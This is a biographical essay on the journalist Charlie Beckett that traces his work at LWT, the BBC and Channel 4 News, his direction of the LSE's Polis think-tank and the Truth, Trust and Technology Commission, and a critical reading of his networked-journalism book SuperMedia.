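# Charlie Beckett's career: from television news to Polis and JournalismAI at the LSE

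## Newspaper and television work before 2006

Charlie Beckett is a British journalist who worked in newspapers and television until 2006, when he moved to the London School of Economics (LSE) as the first director of Polis, its journalism think-tank. Since 2019 he has led JournalismAI, a Polis project on how news organisations can use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly. He went from deciding what a nightly news programme would broadcast to studying how the internet, and later AI, changed such decisions.

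### The broadcasters and the job of programme editor

Beckett worked in television for London Weekend Television (LWT), the BBC and Independent Television News (ITN). LWT was a commercial company that broadcast to London at weekends on ITV, Britain's main advertising-funded channel. The BBC is the national public broadcaster, funded by a licence fee that households pay. ITN is a production company with no channel of its own. It makes the news for ITV and also produces Channel 4 News, the evening news programme of a publicly owned channel that is funded by advertising and buys its programmes from outside producers.

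Beckett was a programme editor at Channel 4 News, which means he was in charge of individual editions and decided what went into them and in what order. A programme editor there ranks below both the deputy editor and the editor, who is responsible for the programme all year round. In Beckett's time the editor was Jim Gray, whom Caitlin Pike quotes under that title in *C4 News chiefs promote Gibbon to political editor*. The ranks were still distinct two decades later. Advanced Television's *Emmett named Channel 4 News Deputy Editor* (2025) reports the return of Becky Emmett, who had been a programme editor there earlier in her career, as deputy to the editor, Esme Wren.

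A textbook chapter, *BBC Ten O'Clock News*, gives a good idea of the work by following the BBC's late bulletin through a single day in May 2006. Kate McAndrew, the editor for that night, was at her desk by 7.30 in the morning. At the first planning meeting she had two candidates for the top story: a government overhaul of pensions, which would affect most viewers but would already have been covered by the earlier bulletins, and an exclusive about compensation for victims of chemical warfare experiments in the 1950s. In the afternoon a correspondent rang from the United States to report that the Enron fraud trial had ended, and she changed the running order. Before seven she had dropped a report on university lecturers' pay, although a crew had gone to Loughborough to film it and a vice-chancellor was already on the train to be interviewed. Craig Oliver, the overall editor, went home at about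 eight, leaving her in charge but keeping his mobile phone on.

Channel 4 News went out at seven, so its editors had three hours less than those on a ten o'clock programme. The division of labour was probably much the same, and it explains why Beckett's memories of the job are so often about deadlines.

### From the South London Press to Channel 4 News

Beckett started on local newspapers in his native south London, according to his LSE staff profile, *Professor Charlie Beckett*. His first job was at the South London Press, according to *Charlie Beckett*, a speaker biography from WAN-IFRA, the world association of news publishers, and he thanks his colleagues there in the acknowledgments to his first book. He told an interviewer for LSE's *Spotlight On... Charlie Beckett* that he fell in love with journalism as a local reporter. According to the staff profile, he entered television at LWT,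 then spent ten years at BBC News and Current Affairs as a senior producer and programme editor before moving to Channel 4 News.

The profile gives no calendar dates for these jobs. The firmest dates are in *SuperMedia*, Beckett's 2008 book arguing that journalists should share the making of news with the public. He writes there that he joined Channel 4 News in 1999 and left in 2006. If he went there straight from the BBC, his ten years at the corporation began in about 1989. Powerbase's *Charlie Beckett*, a wiki page hostile to his politics, preserves a passage from the Polis website that put his combined time at the BBC, LWT and ITN at 20 years. Seven years at ITN and ten at the BBC would leave about three for LWT, starting around 1986, with the South London Press before that. These estimates are based on round numbers, so any of the dates could be out by a year or two.

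The total is also a round number. *Charlie Beckett* (2007), in the British journalists' trade paper Press Gazette, credits him with 20 years' experience, as does Kuhn, who interviewed him for the Huffington Post about *SuperMedia*. But the Polis wording, taken literally, covers only television, and a career of 25 years is quite possible once some years of local reporting are added.

Chartable's *Charlie Beckett*, a podcast description from 2023, says he specialised in politics and international affairs at both the BBC and Channel 4 News, but neither it nor the other biographies name a BBC programme he worked on. Beckett told Kuhn that journalists, himself included, used to "stick out this thing called the '9:00 News'". He may have meant the BBC's main evening bulletin, which went out at nine for many years, but he was talking about scheduled news in general and also mentioned newspapers,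 so the remark does not establish that he worked on that bulletin.

Three biographies describe Beckett as award-winning, but none names a film, a programme or a prize. WAN-IFRA calls him an award-winning filmmaker and editor at LWT, the BBC and ITN. Dataharvest's *Charlie Beckett*, written for a conference of investigative journalists, calls him an award-winning producer and editor, and the Online News Association calls him an award-winning journalist. The LSE's own profile does not use the phrase. He may well have won something, perhaps as part of a team, since television news prizes often go to programmes. But biographies like these tend to be based on text the speaker supplies, so the three may not be independent evidence.

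WAN-IFRA also says he covered the attacks on New York in 2001 and London in 2005 for Channel 4 News. None of these biographies describes his work on the New York attacks. He has described the London coverage himself, and a colleague's account of the same newsroom covers much of the day.

### Uganda, London and the Danish cartoons

*SuperMedia* opens with the stories that persuaded Beckett that journalism "had changed forever". The London bombings and the broadcasts from Uganda happened within days of each other in July 2005. The Danish cartoons reached his newsroom the following winter, but he begins the book with them.

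Channel 4 News planned its Uganda project long in advance. The leaders of the G8, a group of eight large economies, were to meet at Gleneagles in Scotland with Africa high on the agenda. Seven months before the summit, Lagan (2004), in *C4 to broadcast live from Africa during G8 summit*, reported that the programme would cover it from Africa, with African journalists and filmmakers. Jon Snow, the face of the programme from 1989 to 2021 according to Penguin Random House's *Jon Snow*, said the aim was to show viewers how the summit looked to Africans, both those in power and ordinary people. The choice of country depended on technical resources and press freedom laws.

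Beckett edited the programmes, which the team broadcast live every night. He remembers standing with Snow beside the Nile. The team carried what he calls state-of-the-art equipment on a huge flat-bed truck and travelled as far as a remote village where children were still dying of malaria because they had no mosquito nets. It plainly stayed with him that a British newsroom could now broadcast from a village that could not get nets.

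This was less new than Beckett's account suggests. Channel 4 had already run "News from…" broadcasts of the same type in India and Iraq, as Lagan noted, and a truck full of transmission gear belongs to the older kind of television, in which the broadcaster owns all the equipment and chooses all the pictures. Other broadcasters were also reporting from Africa. Pike, previewing the summit coverage, listed Sky News in Zambia, ITV News in Lesotho and CNN in Ethiopia. A more telling detail, which Beckett mentions almost in passing, is that the journalists he met in Uganda were using the internet and mobile phones as basic tools, just as his colleagues in London were.

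Beckett later criticised the BBC's coverage of Africa that summer. In a 2007 article quoted by Powerbase, he asked how the BBC could broadcast "acres of Live8", the charity concerts held before the summit, and still give room to the argument that aid had failed the continent. Dorothy Byrne, Channel 4's head of news and current affairs, had told Lagan that economic analysis would be a key feature of Beckett's own programme.

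According to the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, front-page newspaper coverage of the G8 reached saturation a week before the summit, slipped when London won the bid for the 2012 Olympics on 6 July, and fell sharply the next day. On the morning of 7 July, four British men set off bombs on three Underground trains and a bus in central London, killing 52 people.

Beckett edited Channel 4 News on the day of the London bombings, 7 July 2005. In *7/7*, a post for the third anniversary, he recalled that he had just returned from Africa (Beckett, 2008). In *SuperMedia*, he writes of rushing in to take charge of an extended programme. The wrecked bus and smoking stations were minutes from where he lived and worked, and the next morning he cycled to the office past the sites of the explosions.

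Wale Azeez, a freelance producer, described the same newsroom in *In at the deep end on days of drama*. He does not mention Beckett, so his account is independent evidence of the conditions there. The lights and computers in the office went out first, which people blamed on a power surge. Another Channel 4 journalist wrote in Press Gazette that he rang in from the streets and heard about the power cut, and that people abandoned the surge theory only when news came of the bus. Azeez edited the first pictures and eyewitness accounts and put them in a shared folder, labelled with an agreed prefix so that everyone would see new material as soon as it reached the server. Channel 4 broadcast a news flash at eleven and a programme at noon. After a two o'clock meeting, staff received a schedule for the next 18 hours, which included an hour-long special at 10.50 that night and another programme at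 7.45 the next morning. The building was on high alert, only reporters could leave it, and mobile networks were struggling with the number of calls.

For a day and a half, at least, almost continuous output had replaced the single daily edition with its seven o'clock deadline. Any very large story could have done that in 1999, but in 2005 the public was publishing much more. The Taipei Times (2005) reported hundreds of posts on the community site LiveJournal during the day, many of them transport updates, pleas for missing people or links to news. Technorati, which tracked about 12 million blogs, recorded a 30 per cent rise in blogging. In *Crisis reporting and citizen journalism*, written ten years later, the journalism scholar Stuart Allan called the attacks a decisive turning point because news organisations had relied on pictures that ordinary people took on their phones.

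Beckett's few sentences about the bombings at the start of *SuperMedia* focus on how near the explosions were and on the bombers having been born in Britain. They do not mention pictures from the public. Although such pictures fit his later ideas closely, the passage does not show that he drew those ideas from the events of that day.

The sharpest choice Beckett faced was whether Channel 4 News should show its viewers the drawings of the Prophet Muhammad that the Danish newspaper *Jyllands-Posten* published in September 2005. By the following February the drawings had set off riots in several countries, and the programme had to report the riots. Beckett remembers standing in the newsroom 45 minutes before it went on air, facing questions that nobody could have settled in that time.

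He leaves the outcome out of that passage, but a 2007 post on the Polis blog, LSE's *cartoon clampdown*, supplies most of it. Beckett had shown his summer school students an edition of Channel 4 News in which the cartoons were on screen for 13 seconds. The BBC had given them three, he wrote, filmed so that viewers could not really make them out. He does not say that the edition was his own. But he wrote that all his instincts as a journalist were "to publish and be damned", and a student replied that an editor's decision and an editor's gut instinct are not always the same, "as your experience showed". The likeliest reading is that he showed the cartoons briefly and would have liked to show more.

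He may also have had less freedom than the story of the 45 minutes implies. Greg Dyke (2006), in *Why did the media choose not to show the cartoons of Mohamed?*, reported that senior people at the BBC, Sky and ITN had talked informally and all adopted the same policy, a quick pan across the drawings, so that none of them would stand out. Dyke, a former director-general of the BBC, thought he would have done the same and was uneasy about it. Some people inside ITN considered its caution self-censorship. Dyke gives no date for the conversations, so they may have come after Beckett's deadline, and 13 seconds is rather long for a quick pan.

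Dyke also observed that no British newspaper printed the cartoons, yet they were easy to find on the internet. This point bears more directly on Beckett's later work. An editor who held back a picture in 1999 could be fairly confident that most viewers would never see it, but in 2006 Beckett could decide only whether they saw it on his programme. The cartoons in a Danish newspaper had become his problem because people thousands of miles from Denmark had seen or heard about them. Of the episodes Beckett chose, this one best supports his case.

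Beckett writes that the stories were "in some way all linked" and does not draw a separate lesson from each. He sets them against a change in working conditions that he had seen first-hand. When he joined Channel 4 News in 1999, journalists had to get up and wait for one of a couple of internet terminals to check something online, and managers still rationed mobile phones. Seven years later, every journalist there routinely used both. The BBC chapter describes new equipment that was still unreliable at that time. One correspondent edited his report at home on a portable system, but another's report missed the previous night's programme because the team in Scotland could not get it off a laptop.

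Beckett thought the equipment mattered less than a new "interconnectedness", which convinced him that journalism had reached a tipping point. He wrote this account two years after leaving daily news, at the start of a book he calls a manifesto, so he had a strong incentive to choose stories that supported its argument. He had left in 2006 for the LSE, where the media scholar Roger Silverstone wanted a journalist to help build a think-tank.

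## Founding and running Polis at the LSE

The founders of Polis wanted a place where working journalists and academics would argue with each other about the news. Journalism schools train people for newsrooms and research centres publish mostly for other researchers, so neither quite met the need. In an essay for the media department's twentieth anniversary in 2023, Beckett described the aim as "two-way traffic" between scholars and a rather isolated profession.

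Powerbase's *Polis* outlines the original proposal. The LSE and its partner, the London College of Communication (LCC), planned public lectures, debates and off-the-record seminars, followed by publications recommending changes in policy. LSE researchers would work with LCC staff and journalists to study the media. LCC would host the teaching, which was mainly for working journalists and included a mid-career master's degree.

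### Giddens, Silverstone and the first director

Anthony Giddens, a sociologist and the director of the LSE from 1997 to 2003 according to Policy Connect, created a chair in media and communications, which Roger Silverstone took in 1998. Giddens then backed Silverstone in setting up a separate department in 2003. It was the LSE's first new department in 20 years, and many people there had not wanted it. The department's founders told Almiron Roig (2013), in interviews for *Media and Communication Studies in the UK*, that some academics doubted whether media studies was a field at all, and that the departments already teaching it were reluctant to give it up.

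Beckett also credits Giddens with seeing that the university needed some kind of institution to connect it with journalists. But Giddens left as director three years before Polis opened, and Silverstone built the centre. The media scholar Nick Couldry wrote in The Independent's obituary, *Professor Roger Silverstone* (2006), that Silverstone "led the way" in forming it with LCC. Silverstone had worked in television himself, including on the BBC's coverage of the Apollo moon landing, before starting a doctorate in his late twenties.

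Polis was already running when Beckett arrived. Thomas previewed the launch in Press Gazette, reporting that the new forum had £200,000 available and that its subjects would include blogging, citizen journalism and falling newspaper sales. Charles Clarke, then Home Secretary, gave the inaugural lecture on 24 April 2006, and Beckett took up his post on 1 June. Times Higher Education announced that year that a Channel 4 News programme editor would direct a forum the two institutions had already launched. Beckett's usual title, "founding director", therefore means that he was the first director, not that he founded Polis, although he did most of the work of turning a proposal into an organisation.

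He took a risk in accepting. By his own account he was very happy at Channel 4 News, and the LSE offered him a two-year contract and a small budget with short-term funding. He writes that Silverstone's "charming optimism" about future money helped persuade him. Paying for staff and events probably left little of the £200,000 that Thomas reported.

Silverstone died on 16 July 2006, about six weeks after Beckett started. In a Polis blog post that month, Beckett wrote that he had known Silverstone for six months and that Silverstone had changed the direction of his life. In Polis' *Remembering Roger Silverstone* (2007), he called Silverstone's last book, *Media and Morality*, the think-tank's guiding theoretical work. Silverstone was interested in how the media affect our sense of people far away. He thought the media should keep a "proper distance", showing others as both like and unlike ourselves.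 This was a much more philosophical starting point than that of most newsroom discussions of ethics. Beckett still teaches the book.

### A journalist among academics

Beckett recalls that when he joined the LSE, a senior academic committee questioned whether journalism was important enough to merit even a single optional module within a degree. Beckett is the only source for this, but it fits what Almiron Roig heard about the earlier resistance to media studies.

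He had his own doubts about the academics. Before he moved, much of journalism studies had struck him as obvious, such as research showing that the *Telegraph* was right-wing or that commercial news companies wanted to make a profit. He found the studies of newsrooms uncritical and the histories genteel. He thought they were written either by former journalists, nostalgic or embittered, or by ideologues who did not know how the industry worked. These complaints are sweeping, and he names no books or authors. But he does not exempt his own side from criticism, and he says that colleagues changed his mind about theory. He credits Lilie Chouliaraki, who studies how the news represents suffering, with giving him a framework that connected types of news with larger ideas about humanitarianism.

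The department's founders were also cautious about the internet, the subject that most excited Beckett. In a 2001 text that Almiron Roig quotes, they warned that it should be "neither … reified nor fetishised", and said they would resist students who wanted to study only the digital and the immediate. Such colleagues were well placed to test Beckett's conviction that the internet had changed journalism for good. Robin Mansell, a scholar of communications policy whom he calls a "hard-nosed critic", edited and co-wrote his first academic article.

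Beckett credits Mansell with securing the future of Polis and his chair, but does not explain how. He is a professor of practice, which means the university appointed him for his career rather than a doctorate. "My career was my doctorate," he told the LSE, adding that it would never have accepted him as a student. Almiron Roig dates the appointment to 2013 and notes that only women had held chairs in the department between Silverstone's death and then.

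He also headed the department for what he calls a brief period, while it grew from a small new unit into a medium-sized one. Undated profiles from The Conversation and Wellesley College describe him as the current head and mention his second book, published in 2012, so he held the post at some time after that.

### What Polis did

In his first blog post as director, Beckett promised to bring in media figures to talk about society and public figures to talk about the media, and then to get the two groups to talk to each other.

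The programme announced for the second half of 2007, which Powerbase reproduces, was close to that. A panel would discuss coverage of the Iraq war, in association with the Foreign Policy Centre and a commission on Iraq that Channel 4 had set up. Richard Dearlove, a former head of MI6, would speak about relations between spies and the press. Polly Billington, a BBC journalist on a Polis fellowship, would launch a report on how newsrooms in the Balkans handled hate speech. A seminar in October would bring together chief scientists and journalists to examine reporting on climate change, avian flu and the MMR vaccine. The seminar best matched the original idea, because the people the news was about could question those who produced it.

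Africa was an early interest of Polis. Two years after editing the broadcasts from Uganda, Beckett and his assistant, Laura Kyrke-Smith, edited a report on the role of the media in building African society. The report followed a conference that Polis held with partners including the BBC World Service Trust, the aid charity Concern and the British government's development department. Beckett recalls that other early work ranged from Twitter to community radio in African shanty towns.

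The summer school used *Media and Morality* as its core text and had 28 students in 2008, according to Polis' *Morality and media* (2008). Fellowships gave journalists time to research a subject of their own. One, worth £5,000, was named after Silverstone. Later ones had Nordic partners. In 2018 Carina Tenor, a Swedish journalist, reported on very local news sites in Britain, and Mattias Erkkilä of the Finnish broadcaster Yle looked at whether media companies had any use for blockchain, the shared ledger technology behind cryptocurrencies.

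The annual conference became Polis's largest event. At least 700 people came to the fifth, in 2014, to hear more than 40 speakers, according to LSE's *2014 Polis Journalism Conference*, including Alan Rusbridger, editor of the *Guardian*, and Ian Katz, editor of the BBC's *Newsnight*. The LSE was promoting its own event when it called the conference the most important annual gathering of international journalists in the country, but the attendance was large for a think-tank with a director and very few staff.

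Much of Polis's written output was Beckett's blog. LSE Research Online, the university's publications archive, lists 1,102 items under his name. Only three are journal articles, and most of the rest are blog posts on whatever was in the news, such as "Basil Brush the BBC and bias".

The partnership with LCC seems to have lapsed. The LSE now describes Polis as its own media think-tank, with a "dual mission" of public debate and research, and does not mention LCC or the joint master's degree.

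The sharpest early criticism came from Powerbase, whose editors placed Beckett among "neoliberal commentators" and suggested that Silverstone's ideas were being used, through Polis, to argue for the free market. Their main evidence is his June 2007 article on coverage of Africa, in which he also complained that journalists were too easy on campaigning charities. He did write that reporters should ask whether markets might help to limit global warming, but that falls short of promoting a free-market agenda. In the same month, Polis also launched the Africa report, which came out of a conference held with a campaigning charity. Beckett does not seem to have responded to the criticism.

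Almiron Roig's reservations are better grounded, although she directs them mainly at the department. Its scholars wrote critically about inequality while it charged £16,512 for a master's degree, a fee she thought mostly wealthy students could pay. She also noticed that the department, which had previously tried to influence governments, was becoming more open to the private sector, mainly through Polis. She accepted that the ties were with journalists rather than companies, but thought any institution that wants influence would find it hard to stay independent. Polis faced a similar problem from the start, because it needed the goodwill of the people whose work it was supposed to examine.

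### The Truth, Trust and Technology Commission

The LSE Truth, Trust and Technology Commission (T3), which ran during 2017 and 2018, was the most ambitious attempt to influence policy during Beckett's time at Polis. Beckett directed the commission and led its work on journalism. Sonia Livingstone, a scholar of children's and families' use of the internet, chaired it, and Mansell led the work on the responsibilities of online platforms. The LSE paid for it from a fund for bringing research to a wider public.

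The academics worked with seven outside commissioners, among them the journalists James Ball and John Gapper and two members of Parliament, Damian Collins and Chi Onwurah. The commission held public events and four workshops, and heard from more than 100 experts, according to LSE's *Written evidence submitted by the London School of Economics and Political Science*. The outside commissioners served only as advisers and did not necessarily endorse the recommendations. The LSE was responsible for the final report.

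That report, the LSE Commission on Truth Trust and Technology's *Tackling the Information Crisis*, appeared in November 2018. Its model was William Beveridge's report of 1942, which named five "giant evils" and helped to found the British welfare state. The commission named five of its own:

- confusion, because people are less sure what is true and whom to believe;
- cynicism, because they lose trust even in reliable sources;
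- fragmentation, because the stock of facts that everyone accepts is shrinking;
- irresponsibility, because powerful organisations answer to no clear ethical code;
- apathy, because people withdraw from public life and lose faith in democracy.

The commissioners' evidence was weaker than their language suggested. They said the evidence for the list as a whole was increasingly strong, but conceded that apathy was hard to pin down and that research had shown the most active social media users drew on a wider range of sources than people who rarely went online. They also admitted "huge uncertainty" about the scale of the problem, which researchers could not measure properly because the platforms held the data.

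This gap explains their main proposal, an Independent Platform Agency. It would report to Parliament and cost £40–50 million a year, funded by a levy on the platforms' revenue from social media and search advertising. It could require the large companies to hand over data, such as figures on the most widely shared news stories, and fine those that refused. It would also monitor how well the companies policed themselves and coordinate a national media literacy programme, teaching children and adults to judge what they read and watch. Beckett presented it as "a watchdog – rather than a regulator". If this failed, tougher measures could follow after about five years, including making platforms liable for what they carried or breaking them up.

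The proposal attracted press coverage as far away as the United Arab Emirates, in The National's *Social media giants should fund a UK watchdog, says report*. At the launch, the audience pressed the panel on whether any of it was feasible, according to *LSE’s answer to fake news* in The Beaver, the student newspaper. Damian Tambini, the commission's special adviser, denied that the agency would become a "Ministry of Truth". The worry was reasonable, because although the commissioners rejected any regulator of truth, they wanted the agency to oversee how platforms removed, labelled and ranked material, which is difficult to do for long without taking a view on what is accurate. Polly Curtis, a former editor-in-chief of HuffPost UK, said Facebook's part in spreading misinformation had made her reconsider her reluctance to accept outside regulation of the media.

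Tobitt (2018) pointed out in *Tech giants should pay levy to fund independent watchdog* that MPs had already recommended a levy for media education, and that the Culture Secretary had said one might fund an internet regulator. The T3 plan was distinctive because it called for collecting evidence before deciding on regulation.

British policy went the other way. In *Democracy is at risk from the relentless targeting of citizens with disinformation* (February 2019), the Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, chaired by Collins, called for an end to self-regulation, a compulsory code and a regulator able to take companies to court. Collins, one of T3's advisers, had thus gone well beyond its main proposal within three months. That April the UK government's *Online Harms White Paper* announced plans for a regulator with enforcement powers. Ministers had not yet chosen the body,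 and Ofcom, the broadcasting and telecoms regulator, was only one option, as it recalled in evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025).

The T3 team objected to the plan. Goodman argued in *Online harms white paper* that it addressed companies' behaviour but not their business models, might encourage them to remove too much content, and rested on thin evidence of harm to adults. By October, however, Goodman, Livingstone and Mansell (2019) were telling a House of Lords committee in *LSE T3 Project* that the 2018 report had called for "a regulator". Beckett, who had said the opposite when the report was published, did not sign that submission.

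Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in 2023 and gave the job to Ofcom, and the Independent Platform Agency was never set up. Parallel Parliament's *Social Media* records that Onwurah, who now chairs the Commons science and technology committee, told MPs in July 2025 that the act does too little about legal but harmful content, such as misinformation. Much of what the agency was supposed to monitor falls into that category.

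## Networked journalism: the argument of SuperMedia and the WikiLeaks book

In his first years at Polis, Beckett developed a theory of networked journalism from his impressions of a changing newsroom. In networked journalism, professional journalists share with the public the work of gathering, checking and distributing news. He set out the theory in *SuperMedia* (2008). Four years later he published a book on WikiLeaks, a group that worked largely in secret and fitted the theory badly.

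### From citizen journalism to networked journalism

In the 2000s, news made by non-professionals was usually called "citizen journalism". Jeff Jarvis, an American blogger and journalism professor, used the phrase himself before giving it up, for reasons he explains in his foreword to Beckett's book. He thought journalism was an act anyone could perform, but the phrase defined it by who does it, which implied that somebody could certify journalists and so also decertify them. The phrase also upset professionals. At one conference, a newspaper's online editor told him, with tears in her eyes, that she was a citizen too. He also thought the phrase missed the collaboration that the internet allowed.

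A bystander who posts a picture of an accident on a blog is doing citizen journalism. It becomes networked journalism when a newsroom asks for such pictures, checks them and runs them with its own reporting, and readers then correct the captions. In "Is It a Bird?", the second chapter of *SuperMedia* (2008), Beckett calls this a hybrid of citizen and professional journalism. The professional still filters, edits and packages the news, but changes from a gatekeeper into a "facilitator" who brings people into the story.

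Beckett borrows his definition of networked journalism from Jarvis. Montemayor (2010), in *Networked Journalism*, a review of the book, found this odd for an advocate of the idea. Beckett accepts the definition only "as far as it goes". He wants the term to cover a shift of power from the media to the public as well as an exchange of material, and he calls it both a description and an aspiration. That makes the idea hard to test, because a disappointing example can always count as not networked enough.

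*Crossing boundaries* (2008), an article Beckett wrote with Robin Mansell, is more cautious. They argued that networked journalism encourages people to cross boundaries on a scale that was not possible until recently. More people could tell stories about distant others, and audiences might understand those others better, or misunderstand them more. Roger Silverstone had a similar concern with how the media treat people far away. Beckett and Mansell did not think networked journalism was yet a fully open space for dialogue, and they saw reasons to question whether it would meet its potential.

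*SuperMedia* still includes doubts, but it gives far more space to hope. Beckett told Kuhn that he meant the title slightly ironically and that there was "nothing inevitable" about the benefits. He said journalism could be a tool for genocide or conflict in places like Rwanda and Kenya.

### The argument of SuperMedia

Beckett began by arguing that there was more news than ever, that journalists had more ways of reaching people, and that individuals and economies depended more on information. As examples, he told Kuhn that *The Economist* had grown from two or three hundred thousand copies to more than a million, and that the *Guardian*, a minority newspaper in Britain, had 10 million online readers in the United States.

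The business behind this abundance was failing because advertising revenue was disappearing much faster than new revenue arrived. The online editor of a very successful British paper told Beckett, off the record, that its owners might have to go without a profit for a few years. Beckett saw no past golden age to restore, but he thought the values of journalism were in trouble too, partly through journalists' own fault. They had not properly examined the case for war in Iraq, and American news organisations had been slow to recognise the human disaster Hurricane Katrina caused in New Orleans.

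He concludes that professionals must share the process of production. This would bring people back to the news, supply material that a shrinking newsroom could not afford, and provide a check on mistakes. In 2006 a freelance photographer added extra smoke to a picture of Beirut under Israeli fire. Editors at the news agency Reuters missed the change, but Little Green Footballs, a right-wing American website, noticed it. Reuters withdrew the picture and suspended the photographer. Beckett writes in *Is It a Bird?* that he would always choose Reuters over the website for his news, but that the two together made the process more objective.

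Journalism that survives in this way could then do more good. In a summary for the website openDemocracy, Beckett writes that saving journalism will not in itself save the world, but that healthier news media are a precondition for international development and security.

Beckett's argument is weakest where it connects the remedy to the crisis. Newspapers were losing advertisements, and readers' photographs would not bring them back. Beckett argued that people who help to make the news would be willing to pay for it, probably through some form of subscription. He had little evidence for this in 2008. His favourite example was Rick Waghorn, a former local sports writer who ran a website about Norwich City football club and was just starting to pay his bills. A counterexample was Backfence, a chain of American neighbourhood sites that had closed despite an investment of $3 million.

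### The warehouse fire

Beckett shows how a networked newsroom would work by describing a city newspaper's coverage of an imaginary fire. He credits the journalism lecturer Paul Bradshaw's model of a 21st-century newsroom with helping him structure the process.

| Stage | What the newsroom does | What residents do | What the story becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Hears of an incident from the fire service | Text that a warehouse in Hill Street is burning | A large warehouse is on fire |
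| Draft | Sends out alerts, starts a blog, watches social networks | Send descriptions, photographs and video | The fire is near homes |
| Package | Combines text, sound and maps with links to residents' material | Add witness accounts and commentary | The warehouse stored fireworks, and residents had complained about it |
| Analysis | Maps the distance to homes with residents' help, questions City Hall | Help with the map, track missing people | Politicians blame residents for rejecting a tax rise; nobody is missing or injured |
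| Consolidation | Opens a wiki for debate and a joint neighbourhood blog | Discuss the risks as evidence of delayed reactions to chemicals emerges | The fire has caused numerous chemical injuries |
| Legacy | Stays connected to the new network | Follow long-term effects through a local school's blog | The rebuilt warehouse is safer, and residents agree to fund an alert system |

A traditional newspaper would have sent a reporter, called the fire service and City Hall, and printed one account at its deadline, probably saying that nobody was hurt. The most persuasive part of Beckett's version is that the reporting continues long enough for the chemical injuries to come out. The residents knew about the complaints before any reporter did, and they would be the first to notice a lingering cough.

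But the residents in his example are unusually helpful. None of them sends an old photograph, reports a safe neighbour missing or accuses someone of arson. Although they once rejected a tax rise, they eventually agree to pay for the alert system through local taxes. Beckett admits that real stories do not fit a diagram so easily. He also wants the newspaper to publish the public's material "in relatively unmediated fashion", so a false report would reach readers before anyone had checked it.

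Beckett's best real example comes from Florida. After Hurricane Katrina, the *News-Press* of Fort Myers sued the federal emergency agency for its data on relief payments to local people. There was far too much for its reporters to read, so the paper put everything online and asked readers to look through it. Readers made 60,000 searches within 24 hours and found hundreds of anomalies for journalists to follow up. Beckett says neither the journalists nor the readers could have done this alone. The work also depended on a newspaper with the money and courage to sue the government, and newspapers like that were the ones in trouble.

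### Accuracy, practical steps and Africa

Montemayor's main complaint was that Beckett hardly worries about accuracy. Beckett repeats a rule of thumb from Jay Rosen, a journalism professor in New York, that 1 per cent of citizen journalism is high quality, 10 per cent is acceptable and the rest is poor or banal, and adds that all of it can contribute. Montemayor asked whether letting the public take part in journalism meant accepting less accuracy.

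This is a little unfair, since Beckett discusses the doctored Beirut picture and how hard it was to establish where phone footage of the 2007 protests in Burma came from. But he was impatient with careful checking. At the BBC, about 15 journalists handled material from the public and telephoned contributors to verify it. In 2006 they found enough motorists with misfiring engines to confirm a story about faulty petrol that retailers had denied. Beckett admired the team but criticised the BBC for insisting on strict verification when it could have published material "with caveats". The BBC's position was stronger, because a caveat is easily lost when people pass a picture on.

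Usher (2009), in *Reviewing Global Journalism Studies*, called networked journalism an important contribution but found few practical strategies in the book, which left unclear how journalists were supposed to turn from gatekeepers into facilitators. Beckett's publisher had promised "a practical roadmap", but Usher pointed out that Beckett wrote that he was more interested in "the dynamics than the details". Usher did not count this as a failure, because newsrooms across the West were struggling with the same problem.

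Oddly, Montemayor thought Beckett concentrated so much on practical suggestions that he neglected the wider implications. The two reviewers may have been looking for different things. The book has plenty for an owner to try, but much less for a reporter who has 300 emails about a fire and an hour to write. An owner could, for example, build an online community around the 40,000 readers of *The Lady*, a genteel magazine that still depended on advertisements for nannies.

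Beckett seems to have noticed the gap. In the title of a 2009 post, included in LSE's list of his writing, he asked how to make networked journalism happen now that everyone likes it. He gave a fuller answer the next year, when he announced a report in *The value of networked journalism* (Beckett, 2010). The report had case studies of the BBC, the *Guardian*, Sky, the regional publisher Trinity Mirror, very local news sites and Mumsnet, a website for parents. Polis based it on four years of its own work and new interviews with journalists. By then Beckett was asking whether networked journalism could go on adding value, and in other areas of journalism, which is a narrower and more useful question than how journalism could save the world.

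Usher thought Beckett's account of Africa was too sunny and gave few details beyond the spread of mobile phones. Beckett's openDemocracy article, published before the review, is more specific. It describes a project that let commercial radio listeners take part in polls by text message, and Cédric Kalonji, a radio journalist in the Democratic Republic of Congo whose photo blog linked him to French-speaking readers abroad. Beckett also concedes that every type of media, including community radio, made mistakes during the violence after Kenya's disputed election of December 2007, and that some journalists became "voices for hatred". He hoped that public participation would at least make the media more accountable to their communities. Kenya is an awkward example for him, though, because community radio there was already close to its listeners and still made mistakes.

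Usher's last point was that professionals remain the final storytellers, however much the public contributes. Beckett probably would not have disputed this, since he writes in the introduction to *SuperMedia* that journalists must keep "the final, inner arbitration of the ethics of their work". Yet in the openDemocracy article he says that sharing the work means losing control of authority and impartiality, which he does not see as a grave danger. These positions are hard to reconcile when the public and the editor disagree.

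### Five to ten years to save journalism

Beckett estimated in 2008 that there were "five years – perhaps ten" to save journalism. The longer deadline passed in 2018. He never said what would count as saving it, so nobody can say exactly how accurate the forecast was, but parts of his reasoning can be checked.

His diagnosis of journalism's financial trouble has held up, but he was too hopeful about how long it would last. In *Is It a Bird?* he expected a cash-flow crisis of five years or so while companies retooled. In March 2013 he told the Madrid Press Association that even when digital income overtook print income, revenue and profit would be much lower than before. Mediatrends' *AI's silent hand behind the newsroom reinvention* (2025) cites that speech and Press Gazette's count of job cuts in the British and American news industries, which were at least 8,000 in 2023 and a still high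 4,000 or so in 2024.

He also changed his goal, saying in Madrid that the task was to save journalism "however it is made", and not the existing industry. This made success much easier to claim, though it was not quite a retreat, because he had already written in 2008 that there was no reason to need so many newspapers. In 2025 he told Mediatrends that mainstream media were no longer the only major source of information and were "not that important". On balance, he thought journalism had become more varied and engaging than when much of it came from press releases.

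Beckett's promise about trust has held up worst. He wrote that networked journalism "increases trust and transparency", and by the 2010s newsrooms everywhere were using pictures and comments from the public. Yet the latest Edelman trust survey cited by Mediatrends found that more than half the population distrusted the media in 14 of the 28 countries covered. Political polarisation probably explains much of this, and trust might have fallen further without any openness, but there is no sign of the recovery he hoped for.

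### WikiLeaks: from publishing alone to working with newspapers

WikiLeaks, the website led by Julian Assange, publishes confidential documents leaked to it. In June 2011, while finishing a book about it, Beckett posted a passage from an early draft. In LSE's *WikiLeaks and the threat of the new news* (2011), he wrote that journalism no longer controlled the reporting of new events, and that this reporting now happened in networks where both citizens and journalists acted as curators. *SuperMedia* had been mostly about professional journalists opening their work to the public, but by 2011 he was describing news that did not need to go through them.

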